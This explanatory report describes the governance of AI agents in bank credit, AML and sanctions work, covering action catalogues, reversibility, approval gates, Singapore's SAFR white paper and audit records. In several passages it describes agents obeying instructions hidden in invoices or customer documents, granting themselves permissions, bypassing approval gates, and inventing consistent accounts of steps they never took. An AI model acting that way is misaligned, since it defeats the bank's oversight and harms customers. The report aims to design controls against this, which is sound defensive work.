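Multiplying averages can also understate the harm if the factors rise together. A fault that makes the agent overlook links between accounts would be most likely to affect large, organised schemes, where each missed alert is also more serious. Banks call this wrong-way risk, and Nagaraj and Lee include it in their model. They also treat harm as having several dimensions. The trouble a frozen account causes an innocent customer and the police's loss of a lead are hard to express in dollars, so a bank may prefer to set a separate limit for each.

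A loan book becomes safer as it grows because borrowers mostly default for separate reasons. According to Nagaraj and Lee, this doesn't hold for a group of agents built on the same language model, since one fault can affect them all at once, however many there are. The bank's inventory should therefore let staff find, within minutes, every deployment that uses a given model.

### Are ordinary software controls enough?

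Some bankers would consider all this excessive for an agent that can't close an alert. Banks already test software, restrict its access, log what it does and control changes to it. They don't send a search engine or a spreadsheet template to the validation team, although both influence what an officer reads. A memo isn't a quantitative estimate, so it isn't a model output under the American definitions from either 2011 or 2026. Validation is also slow. If it delays a useful agent by six months, analysts will work through the backlog by hand in the meantime, and they will miss things too. According to the first American Banker piece, SR 11-7 was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also addresses the risk of not using models.

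The argument about numbers is the weakest of these. An agent that ranks 4,000 alerts has estimated how suspicious each one is, whether or not it displays a score. If it displayed "82 out of 100" instead of "recommend escalation", few people would deny that this was an estimate.

Ordinary software testing can also miss bad recommendations. A tester can check that a program adds up deposits correctly because there is a right answer, but no specification defines when a series of deposits becomes suspicious. An agent can therefore pass every software test, stay within its access rights and still recommend closing the wrong alerts. Detecting those errors requires the kind of outcomes analysis that MRM provides.

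SR 11-7's definition of model risk also favours covering an agent that decides nothing, because the harm it describes comes from decisions based on a model's output, even when a person makes them. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case, when it considered how strongly lenders drew on a credit score that did not itself approve or refuse loans.

A bank can measure how much an agent's advice affects decisions. It could give analysts a random sample of alerts with the evidence but no ranking or recommendation, and compare their decisions with those on similar alerts that include the ranking and recommendation. If the decisions are nearly the same, ordinary controls may be enough for the recommendation, though the bank would still need to check that the evidence is complete. If analysts escalate noticeably more alerts without the recommendation, the agent is influencing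 which customers the bank reports, and the bank should validate it as a model.

A bank can avoid some of the validation work by splitting the agent into two deployments. One could retrieve transactions and fill in forms under ordinary software controls, while the other ranks alerts and makes recommendations under full model-risk management. The validation team would then have a smaller system to test, and the bank could change the retrieval tools without repeating every test of the recommendations, as long as the second deployment still receives the same evidence.

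## What goes into an action catalogue, and which actions can be undone?

Once a bank has listed an agent in its inventory, it has to decide what the agent may do. An action catalogue is the written list of what the agent may do on its own, what it may do only with an officer's approval, and what it may never do. One way to sort the actions is by how easily the bank could undo them, since correcting a bad draft takes minutes and money sent to the wrong person may never come back. This works less well for closing alerts, holding payments and refusing loans, because the bank can reverse these in its own records without repairing all the harm.

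### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form, the Agent Reliability Profile, that includes an action catalogue. Their September 2026 paper is a working draft for comment, so the categories may change.

A Profile makes one claim about one deployment: the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated area of work, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is

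S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

The letters stand for the agent's level of autonomy (T), its area of work (O), the actions it may take (A⁺), the actions it may not take (A⁻) and the controls around it (C). The full Profile adds the evidence, the minimum standards the agent must meet, the conditions under which the claim stops being valid, and the issuer's signature.

A tester can disprove each part. The claim about actions fails if the agent's login allows any action outside A⁺, even one the agent has never taken. The claim about controls fails if the bank's documents describe a control that the running system lacks. The claim applies only within its scope, so good results on structuring alerts don't support using the agent on sanctions hits.

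The prohibited list is useful even though any action missing from the permitted list is already outside the claim. Testers can use it to choose which actions to try to get the agent to take. It also makes it harder for someone to add a "close case" tool during a routine upgrade without anyone noticing.

### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues sort everything an agent might do into twelve classes:

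| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Memos, narratives, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Propose a disposition, set priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write to internal records | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
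| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, contact a third party | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within limits | Place a hold, block a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, settle a trade | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | File a SAR | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
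| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifies what the agent can do |

The order reflects consequences as well as reversibility, so placing a hold comes after notifying a customer, even though a hold is easier to undo. The last two classes are placed there because of what they make possible. An administrator can reverse a permission change in seconds, but an agent that can alter permissions may be able to give itself permission for every other class of action before that happens.

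On this scale alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for an officer to approve with one click. Hsu and colleagues add that reading can be considerably riskier when the agent has access to sensitive data. They leave data leaks and theft out of the Profile, which is a significant gap for AML work because even the existence of a SAR is secret.

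### The alert-triage example in full

The draft's worked example is an agent that triages retail alerts about structuring and rapid movement of funds. It is allowed actions in classes A1 to A4, so it may read, analyse, draft and recommend. It may not decide cases, file reports, freeze accounts, contact customers or third parties, or share customer data outside the case.

Three controls apply. An analyst approves every disposition, the agent has read-only access to customer data, and the system keeps a record that preserves the evidence. The agent also has to meet four "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good average performance can't offset:

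- It never attempts a prohibited disposition, filing or customer contact.
- It never invents a fact in a narrative.
- It recognises cases outside its area often enough to pass a set threshold.
- Tests confirm that it handles customer data properly.

Under the first condition, an agent fails if it tries to close a case, even if the system stops it. This is sensible because the attempt shows what the agent would do if someone set its permissions wrongly.

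It is harder to establish that an agent never invents facts. If testers find no invented facts in 300 narratives, the true rate could still be almost 1% of narratives. For an agent that works 4,000 alerts a month, that would be nearly 40 narratives a month. The example doesn't specify how many narratives to test.

The claim doesn't cover other jurisdictions, looser controls or other types of alert, such as those involving complex shell companies. It expires after one month, or sooner if there is a material change to the model, the tools, the types of alert or the controls. At that rate, a bank with 50 such agents would renew 600 Profiles a year, which is realistic only if software does most of the testing.

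### A catalogue for three agents

A catalogue for the credit, AML and sanctions agents might begin like this:

| | Agent may | Officer must approve | Agent may never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit file | Retrieve the accounts and credit report; draft the memo | Save extracted figures in the loan system; ask the applicant for a missing document | Approve or decline the loan |
| AML alert | Recommend closing or escalating | Merge related alerts into one case | Close an alert; file a SAR; contact the customer |
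| Sanctions hit | Compare the two identities | Ask the importer for the director's passport | Release or block the payment; change the matching threshold |

In the middle column, the agent prepares an action and the bank's systems carry it out once an officer approves. In the right-hand column, the agent has no means of acting. An officer closes the alert or releases the payment through their own login, and a change to the matching threshold goes through the bank's usual process for system changes.

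Customer contact appears in two columns. The credit agent can draft a request for missing accounts, and the worst likely result is a confused applicant. The AML agent might reveal a SAR, so under this catalogue it may not contact the customer at all.

Even saving a figure should need approval. If the credit agent saves the bakery's loan payments as $5,600 instead of $4,400, every later calculation will use the wrong number, and people will assume that someone has checked it. Approval helps only if the officer compares the figure with the original documents.

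No catalogue will list everything an agent might try. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests denying by default any new action that has no approval policy. A bank can then add safe actions as needed, instead of discovering dangerous ones after the agent has taken them.

### Credentials make the catalogue real

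An action catalogue restricts an agent only if the bank's systems enforce it. *Governance as Code*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes human oversight that exists in policy documents "but nowhere in the running system". Instructing the agent not to close cases isn't enough, because it may misread the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in a customer's document. IMDA recommends access controls that stop the agent from calling forbidden tools.

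Suppose the AML agent needs to save its draft narrative, but the case-management system has a single "edit case" permission that covers notes, priority and status. If the bank grants this permission, the agent can also close alerts, even if the catalogue doesn't allow it. Hsu and colleagues would record this conflict in a Level 1 Profile, which a bank compiles from its own documents and settings. For Level 2, the bank tests what the agent can actually do. Level 3 requires an independent assessor to run the tests.

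The bank could fix the problem by putting a small program between the agent and the case system. The program would accept a case number and some text, save the text as a draft, and do nothing else. The agent would then have no way to change the alert's status, whatever its reasoning.

The sanctions agent needs the same treatment. The payment system should reject its login, so that only an officer's login can release a payment. This protection is lost if the agent works in the officer's browser, because it can click anything she can and the payment system would record its clicks as hers. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and no more permissions than the person it acts for. That limit on permissions is too loose for a sanctions agent, which should have much less authority than the officer because she may release payments.

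Large banks already plan to work in a similar way. In comments to the FSB, JPMorganChase says its practices for governing agents include delegated authority, access limited to what each agent needs, and escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions.

Writing a catalogue for each agent becomes impractical when staff build their own. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. They suggest that such a platform also have a Profile, with a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. Software would make every action outside the ceiling unavailable, so a single agent that got past it would disprove the platform's claim and void the Profiles of all the agents that depend on it.

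### What several agents can do together

Three agents can each stay within their own catalogues and still together do something the bank has forbidden all of them to do. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it.

Suppose one agent is allowed to update suppliers' bank details, another to prepare payments to known suppliers, and a third to submit prepared payments below €50,000. If a fraudster emails an invoice with new bank details, the three agents could send him €40,000 without an officer seeing it. Banks separate these duties among employees so that a fraudster would have to deceive or recruit several people. The separation protects less when all three agents run on the same language model and each accepts the previous one's output.

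Secrets can leak in the same way. The AML agent writes "SAR filed, monitor closely" in a customer profile, treating the entry as an internal note. The credit agent reads the profile while preparing a loan file and mentions "recent compliance concerns" in a draft letter to the customer. Neither agent has permission to tell a customer about a SAR, but the letter could reveal that one was filed.

Testing the agents one at a time would miss both problems. Hsu and colleagues therefore want a Profile for the whole system, which records what the agents can do together and where the controls are. In these examples, a bank could require a person to confirm any change to bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file. It could also keep SAR information in a system the credit agent can't read. IMDA recommends that agents generally not be allowed to pass their permissions to one another.

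### What can a bank restore?

The FSB's June consultation report warned that correcting an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible for humans", in a passage that 11/11 AI, which sells controls for agents, quotes in its submission. The difficulty depends on what the mistake damaged. Money, the bank's legal position, secrecy, time and a customer's standing are worth checking separately.

| Mistake | Money | Legal position | Secrecy | Time | Customer's standing |
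|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert that needed a SAR | Only if it is still there | Partly, by filing late | – | No | – |
| Holding a harmless payment | Yes | Usually | – | No | Mostly |
| Refusing a loan because of an error | Partly, by lending later | Partly, with a corrected letter | – | No | Partly |
| Filing a SAR on an innocent customer | – | – | – | – | Partly, by amending the report |
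| Telling a customer about a SAR | – | No | No | – | – |
| Paying a sanctioned person | Rarely | No | – | No | – |

Each cell shows whether the bank can restore what it lost, and a dash means the mistake doesn't usually put that at risk. Banks will disagree about some entries, but a single grade for each row would leave out most of this information.

Closing an alert is semi-reversible on the Profile's scale. An investigator can reopen the alert about the shop owner's four $9,500 deposits in seconds, but first someone needs a reason to look at it again. If a sample check finds the mistake after three months, the bank can still file a report, but the owner may have moved the money abroad by then. Closures are also harder to undo in large numbers. If an agent's fault leads analysts to close 5,000 alerts wrongly, and investigators can review 100 a day, a full review will take 50 working days.

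Holding a payment usually only delays it. If the importer's supplier turns out to be harmless, the bank releases the €40,000, although the supplier may already have sold the furniture to someone else. Blocking the payment changes the money's legal position, even though the money stays at the bank in both cases. A US bank generally needs authorisation from OFAC before it can release blocked money. A catalogue should therefore list holding and blocking separately.

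None of the examples in the Profile's twelve classes is a credit decision. Refusing a loan combines at least two classes, because the bank records a decision internally (A6) and then sends a letter (A7). If the approver finds the duplicated van loan a week later, she can call the bakery's owner and offer him the money, but by then he may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. To the bank, a mistaken refusal looks safer than a mistaken approval, because the bank can still lend next month but can't easily get back money the owner has spent on ovens. For the owner, a mistaken refusal may be worse, so a bank that considers only its own losses will give its agent too much freedom to recommend refusals.

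A bank can amend a SAR but can't unsend it, and investigators may already have read the first version. The Profile rightly grades filing as irreversible, though the practical harm to most innocent customers is probably small.

Even a "fully reversible" draft can be undone only until someone acts on it, and an officer may do so within a minute. In a hypothetical case from FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a system summarises a loan application and invents a prior bankruptcy, which leads to an unfair refusal. Anyone could have deleted the false statement before the lender relied on it.

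Compensation can make up for lost money but for little else. The *Agentic Risk Standard (ARS)* (2026) proposes holding an agent's fee in escrow until someone has evaluated its work. If the agent handles a customer's funds, the agent's provider would post collateral, and the customer could buy cover against losses. A bank with such cover might get back €40,000 that its agent had sent to a sanctioned supplier, but it would still have violated sanctions.

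### When doing nothing can't be undone

The Profile's classes grade what an agent does, so an agent that stops and waits looks safe, and often is. For example, if the sanctions agent breaks down, the screening software keeps holding the importer's payment, and an officer can release it later.

When an AML agent breaks down, the effect is the opposite, because an alert normally leaves the customer's account open. The shop owner can keep moving money while the alert waits in a queue. If the bank has already decided that the activity is suspicious, the 30-day filing period is also running, and a missed deadline can't be undone. A similar problem arises in the UK if a bank freezes a customer's money too late, because the freeze can't bring back what he has already withdrawn.

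Even a prohibition that works perfectly can cause this kind of harm. Barring the AML agent from filing SARs prevents mistaken reports, but it also makes every report depend on an officer being available, so the bank needs enough officers to file them.

As well as listing permissions, a catalogue should state the deadline for each action that waits for an officer, who takes over if the officer is absent, and what happens to the customer's money in the meantime. Under the AML entry, for example, any escalated alert might go to a second investigator after two working days. The agent can track the deadline and remind people, which carries little risk because an unnecessary reminder is easy to ignore.

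### Can review replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee give a mathematical argument for putting some actions in the "never" column. They consider three kinds of control. Review catches harmful actions, reversal undoes them or limits how far they spread, and prevention makes the agent unable to take them. According to their theorem, no amount of review and reversal can replace prevention if the possible harm is irreversible and large enough.

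They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which here means the worst 1% of the agent's tasks. Suppose an irreversible mistake happens in a share p of tasks and costs at least θ each time. Without prevention, the expected shortfall is at least

θ × min(1, p / 0.01).

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, p is about 0.59% and θ is $50,000. The mistake can then account for 59% of the worst 1% of tasks, so the average loss across that 1% is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500. The bank is willing to accept $2,500. In their simulation, the average loss was nearly $148,000 because most of the mistakes cost much more than $50,000. All the inputs are illustrative.

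In the proof, strengthening review and reversal as far as possible removes the recoverable harm but leaves the irreversible harm, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that review can't intercept the irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption, so the theorem doesn't show whether a bank's own review works. The bank can still use it as a check before building anything, with only estimates of how often the mistake would happen and the least it would cost.

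A bank that measured risk only by its 99th-percentile loss could overlook a mistake that happens in fewer than 1% of tasks. In one of the simulations, adding review and reversal brought the 99th-percentile loss below the bank's limit, but expected shortfall stayed above it.

The assumption won't hold for a bank with a working approval gate, because the gate intercepts the action. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and call their result "not a universal law". If review stops the harmful action with probability q, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q. If officers caught 90% of mistakes, regardless of size, the paper's simulated expected shortfall would fall to about $14,800, still almost six times the limit. Officers would have to catch about 98% to meet the limit.

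The value of q depends on what officers notice. If an officer approves everything, q is zero even though the gate stops every action. Even a good catch rate can leave too many mistakes at high volume. In another of the simulations, review left about 6.6 irreversible mistakes per 10,000 tasks, which is about 660 a year for an agent that handles a million tasks in that time.

Nagaraj and Lee also count it as prevention if an irreversible action goes through a separate path that has its own authorisation and involves no agent. A sanctions agent without permission to release payments meets that standard if the officer releases them through another system. But the officer still reads the agent's memo, and if the agent clears Morozenko's company in its memo and the officer accepts that, the payment leaves the bank just as if the agent had released it. Removing the permission stops the agent from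 acting alone, but protection against a bad recommendation still depends on q.

The model counts harm from what the agent does, but not harm from a report that nobody files or mistakes that people make when they take over, such as the Bank of Scotland employee's belief that a customer was no longer on the UK sanctions list. It therefore doesn't settle how a bank should divide work between agents and people. The case for prevention is strongest for releasing payments, where the harm comes from acting and waiting does fairly little harm. For AML alerts, the bank also has to prevent delay, which it can't do by taking permissions away.

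### How Singapore uses reversibility

IMDA issued its framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports. The framework is guidance for organisations in any industry and is separate from the AI risk-management guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued for financial institutions in October.

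IMDA lists reversibility as one of ten factors for judging the risk of using an agent, along with factors such as access to sensitive data, the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. It has no equivalent of the twelve classes. A change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. For example, approving the baker's loan changes only a field in a database, but he may order his ovens the same afternoon. This criterion is a useful addition to the Profile's grades because it draws attention to effects outside the bank's own systems.

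Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators, and record and test whatever the bank has chosen. IMDA, by contrast, recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. If a bank applied this literally, an officer would have to approve every routine email acknowledging a loan application, which would take attention she needs for difficult files. A bank could reasonably let the agent send a fixed acknowledgement and require approval for messages the agent writes itself.

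The framework includes case studies in which companies describe their own systems. Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. The agents extract figures, draft and check, but they can't start work on their own or decide whether to accept a customer. People review both the figures from the financial documents and the final memo, so they can catch a wrong figure before the bank's conclusions depend on it.

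Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, gives its payroll agent more freedom. Each month, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent can therefore start an irreversible payment, but only within the maximum the director has set. This limits the total loss but does not guarantee that each employee receives the right salary.

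Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated requests every two weeks. IMDA reports that Dayos chose this approach because every action in that group is reversible, so staff can correct errors without lasting damage.

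That reasoning is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, an administrator can withdraw it after the audit, but by then the employee may have had up to two weeks to read the files. In a bank, the folder might contain SARs. A bank that used this system could let the agent reset passwords for ordinary accounts but send requests for access to confidential files to the person responsible for those files.

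## How does an approval gate work, and what record does it leave?

An approval gate is a control outside the agent that stops an action until an authorised person approves it. It applies to the actions that an action catalogue lists as needing an officer's approval. A well-built gate ties each approval to what the officer saw, so that nobody can use that approval to release a different payment. The gate's record shows who approved what and when, but it includes the reason only if the officer writes one down.

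### Singapore's design for a gate

On 3 July 2026 MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a 22-page white paper on such gates. Its eight industry co-authors include HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026). "Runtime" is the moment when an agent tries to act, after a bank has tested and approved it.

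According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR sets no supervisory expectations and doesn't anticipate what future supervisory guidance will require. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary for financial firms, still advises them to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because MAS's earlier voluntary AI frameworks came to shape its conversations with firms. That is a reasonable guess, but MAS hasn't said that inspectors will ask.

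Before acting, an agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that then handle the request.

The agent identity component first checks that the request comes from a registered agent. If two agents share a login, the bank can't tell which one sent the request.

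The controls repository holds the rules that apply to the proposed action. These rules come from the law, the bank's policies and any limits the customer has set. Some checks give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a payment is below a limit. Others, such as whether the agent's evidence is good enough, often give only a probability. A bank can test a payment-limit check thoroughly, but it should expect its checks on evidence to be wrong some of the time.

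The disposition engine applies those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. SAFR uses "disposition" for the gate's answer to a proposed action, not for the decision that ends a case. According to Boksic, the answer depends on whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. For the agents in credit, AML and sanctions work, the outcomes might look like this:

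| Outcome | What the gate does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Stops the action | The AML agent tries to close an alert |
| Escalate | Holds the action until a person decides | The sanctions agent wants to ask an importer for a director's passport |
| Auto-execute | Lets the action proceed | The AML agent saves a draft narrative |
| Observe | Lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring | The credit agent retrieves far more files than usual |

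"Observe" suits actions the bank can correct afterwards. It would be a poor choice for an agent that starts opening suspicious activity reports (SARs), because the agent will have read them by the time someone looks at the flag.

The audit log records each of these answers. Staff and software can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving a trace.

Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR includes case studies from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, OCBC and Bank of Singapore. The case study closest to credit and AML work covers wealth management, where agents review documents and write structured assessments within narrow limits. The aim is to make compliance reviews faster and more consistent, though Rajah & Tann Asia gives no figures for either. In another case study, on payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions by themselves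 within limits the institution has set.

The treasury case shows that SAFR doesn't require a person to approve every action. The white paper, as quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, calls oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the speed and volume of agents' decisions. That may be true of routine transfers between a company's own accounts, but it's less convincing for sanctions holds, because screening has already separated them from ordinary payments and a person has to review many of them anyway.

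SAFR also has little to offer where an agent only recommends, because a mistaken memo isn't an action that the gate can stop.

### Releasing a held payment of $250,000

Suppose a US machinery dealer is paying $250,000 to a manufacturer in Turkey. At 10:05 the bank's screening software holds the payment because the manufacturer has nearly the same name as a company on the US sanctions list. The agent compares the two companies' addresses and registration numbers, finds that both differ, and recommends release. Its catalogue doesn't allow it to release payments, so the sanctions officer starts the release herself at 11:30. The times and limits are invented.

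The gate first checks her authority. She logs in with a physical security key, which the agent can't use, and the gate looks her up in the bank's current list of delegated authorities, which allows her to approve releases of up to $500,000. The gate would block her from approving the payment if her authority had lapsed the day before, or if she had entered or edited the payment herself.

It then displays the exact action: release $250,000 from the dealer to the manufacturer, with the full account number and the receiving bank's name. These details come from the payment system, not the agent's memo. If the memo contained a wrong account number, an officer who relied on it could approve one payment while the bank sent another. A button labelled "accept recommendation" has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify what she is accepting.

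She approves at 11:42. The gate ties her approval to this payment by calculating a fingerprint of its details:

fingerprint = H(payment number, amount, currency, sender, beneficiary, account).

H is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any data into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The same payment details always give the same fingerprint, and changing even one digit of the account number almost certainly gives a different one. The gate puts the fingerprint, her identity and an expiry time into the approval and signs it electronically. Immediately before sending the money, the payment system recalculates the fingerprint and refuses the payment if it doesn't match the one in the approval. It also marks the approval as used, so nobody can present it twice.

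The bank's policy requires two approvers for releases above $100,000. The gate picks the second approver from a rota and checks that he has enough authority and isn't also the first approver. The agent can't choose him, because it might learn which officer approves fastest and send everything to that officer. The second approver sees the same payment and evidence as the first, but sees the first approver's conclusion only after recording his own. Both approvals must carry the same fingerprint. The gate also adds up recent payments to the same beneficiary. Otherwise, the dealer could split the $250,000 into three payments of about $83,000, each needing only one approver.

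He approves at 12:10, and the payment joins a batch that leaves at 12:30. Both approvals expire at 13:42, two hours after the first. The officers based them on what they knew at the time, and OFAC could add the manufacturer to its list that afternoon. A short expiry reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so the bank should also screen the payment against the current list just before it leaves.

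At 12:20 the dealer emails to say that the manufacturer has changed banks, and an employee enters the new account number. The amount and the company's name are the same, but the fingerprint no longer matches, so both approvals are void. The officers never considered the new account, and the email may have come from a fraudster who broke into the dealer's mailbox. The payment goes back on hold, the software screens the new details, and both officers start again.

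This will sometimes annoy a customer who has only corrected a typing error. The bank can leave details that don't affect where the money goes, such as an internal note, out of the fingerprint, but it would be unwise to let the agent judge which changes are harmless. The payment system also has to compare the fingerprint and send the money as a single operation. Otherwise, someone could change the account between the check and the payment.

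### What happens when nobody answers

Suppose instead that the second officer is in a meeting and misses the request. After 45 minutes the gate passes it to a deputy. If the deputy doesn't respond either, the first approval expires at 13:42 and the payment stays on hold. Silence should never count as approval, because a fraudster could then get a payment through by timing it for when officers are busy.

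Many banks have less structure than this. The SAFR white paper describes escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". Boksic summarises this as having no deadline and no audit record, which means an officer can miss an email without anybody finding out.

A timeout leaves the payment on hold, but if the manufacturer is the sanctioned company, a US bank has to block the money and report to OFAC, and a hold does neither. Waiting is also a poor default for AML alerts, because the account stays open in the meantime, so when those requests time out, the gate should pass them to another investigator and warn a manager.

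### Why the gate sits outside the agent

If the agent's own code decided when to ask for approval, the same mistake that made approval necessary could also stop the agent from asking for it. An agent that misread $250,000 as $25,000 would conclude that one approver was enough. An agent might also follow an instruction hidden in an invoice to treat the payment as already approved. Validation doesn't rule out such failures. *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure* (11/11 AI) argues that a model that has passed every test can still attempt a transfer above its limit. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, and *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) discusses these incidents as a problem for finance chiefs.

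A bank can connect an agent to a SAFR gate in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. It can build the agent to produce a governance record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. A gateway is easier to add to an agent that the bank already runs, and harder for the agent to skip. With either design, the payment system should reject any release without a valid approval. Otherwise an agent could bypass the gate by reaching the payment system another way.

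The governance envelope needs a similar check, because the agent fills it in. The white paper acknowledges that hidden malicious instructions could lead an agent to invent an internally consistent account of its steps. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with a separate record of the requests that reached the bank's systems. He writes for Treblle, which sells software for recording such requests, but the advice is sound. If the agent reports searching a company registry but the bank's network has no record of the request, the search probably didn't happen.

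### What can an examiner reconstruct later?

Three years after the bank released the $250,000, an examiner may ask how the agent concluded that the manufacturer wasn't the sanctioned company. The bank has the memo, but the supplier may have withdrawn the language model that wrote it. If the bank reruns the case on the current model, it learns only what that model would write today.

Han calls this kind of shortfall the Verifiability Gap:

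gap = max(0, verification required − verification available).

An agent with more authority needs more verification. How much verification is possible depends on whether the bank can faithfully explain why the agent acted as it did and whether it can reconstruct the process. Keeping the agent's inputs, its outputs and whatever one agent passed to another helps a lot with explanation. Reconstruction is harder because it often requires a model the bank doesn't own. Han doesn't calculate the gap between the verification needed and the verification available for any actual decision. His four studies test how well systems reproduce decisions, which is only part of what that calculation would require.

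To test how a supplier's updates change a model's answers, Han constructed 32 cases in credit, trading, AML and portfolio management. He ran each case three times on each of four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in every case. Agreement with the first release then fell to 29 of 32 cases (0.906), and every changed answer was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so a bank couldn't have used the overall rate to tell which old decisions to recheck.

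Suppliers can also withdraw the settings a bank might fix to make a model's answers repeatable. Claude Opus 5 no longer lets users set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. It still gave its usual answer in 959 of 960 runs, and the one exception turned a clear credit approval into a referral. Han rightly warns against treating this as an error rate. For a single agent on a strong model, though, new model releases seem to be a bigger problem than randomness.

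Han's next study kept the same 32 cases and the same model, a small version of Meta's Llama with three billion parameters, but changed how many agents shared the work. With the temperature at zero, a single agent and a group of ten each gave the same answers on every run, but they agreed with each other in only 16 cases. A bank that splits one agent's work among ten may therefore change its decisions without changing its policy or its model.

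He then let the answers vary and tried up to 50 agents. Consistency was 0.750 with five agents and recovered to 0.875 with 40, but the larger group had largely stopped distinguishing between cases. It escalated all eight AML cases, including some that a single agent had cleared. This may be partly because each agent summarises the work of earlier ones. If one drops an applicant's second income from its summary, a later agent that sees only the summary can't recover it. A bank that runs agents in a chain should therefore keep what each one passed on, as well as the final memo.

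The credit score that moved by 0.0092 comes from Han's third study, which used no language model. He used FICO's data on real applications for home-equity credit lines. He trained an ordinary statistical model with five variables on 5,808 applications, and a refreshed version on 7,745. The two ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well on 1,937 other applications, with accuracy scores of 0.7901 and 0.7899, but the decision changed for 23 applicants.

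One of them had an estimated risk of 0.5580 under the old version and 0.5488 under the new one. The lender's rule was to refuse applicants at 0.55 or above, so this applicant moved from refusal to referral for further review. Under the old version, all 23 had estimates within 0.0161 of a threshold. An explanation from the new version, even if accurate about that version, would be no use to an applicant refused under the old one.

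Han had kept the old version of the model, so he could reproduce the refusal exactly and test the reasons given for it. He changed three of the applicant's details, one at a time, and each change turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. The best argument for preserving models is that a bank needs the old model to check whether the reasons in its letter were the real ones.

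In the last study, Han gave 32 of these real applications to agents built on two small Llama models. The old statistical model had refused 12, referred 10 and approved 10. A single agent with the temperature set to zero approved all 32. Its records were identical in every run, so it would score perfectly on reproducibility. With 50 agents, the smaller model refused 30 applications and the larger one referred 30.

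Banks would probably use much stronger models than these, 32 applications is a small sample, and the old model's decisions weren't necessarily correct. But Han also tried a leading commercial model on the constructed cases, and its answers became far less varied as he added agents. An examiner told that an agent always gives the same answer should ask for cases in which it gave different answers to different customers.

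Many banks could lose the ability to rerun old decisions at the same time. In US mortgage data for 2019 to 2023, from the six states with the most applications, Han found that two automated underwriting systems handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated decisions each year. If banks came to depend on two or three language models to the same extent, one supplier's update could leave every bank using its model unable to reproduce old cases. Han hasn't shown that this has happened.

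Because the agent only drafted the memo on the $250,000 payment, the examiner mainly needs the evidence it retrieved, the memo itself, and the officers' reasons for agreeing. Nobody can rerun an officer's judgment from three years ago, and regulators accept that. Rerunning the agent would matter more if the bank had let it clear the hit by itself, since there would then be no officer to ask.

### What the agent did and why the officer agreed

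SAFR's audit log is supposed to include the governance envelope, the limits on the agent's authority, the rules the gate applied, the outcome and its basis, and how long each stage took. With this record, a reviewer could answer most questions about whether the bank followed its own procedure. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* predicts that firms will need evidence that someone authorised each action and that exceptions reached a person.

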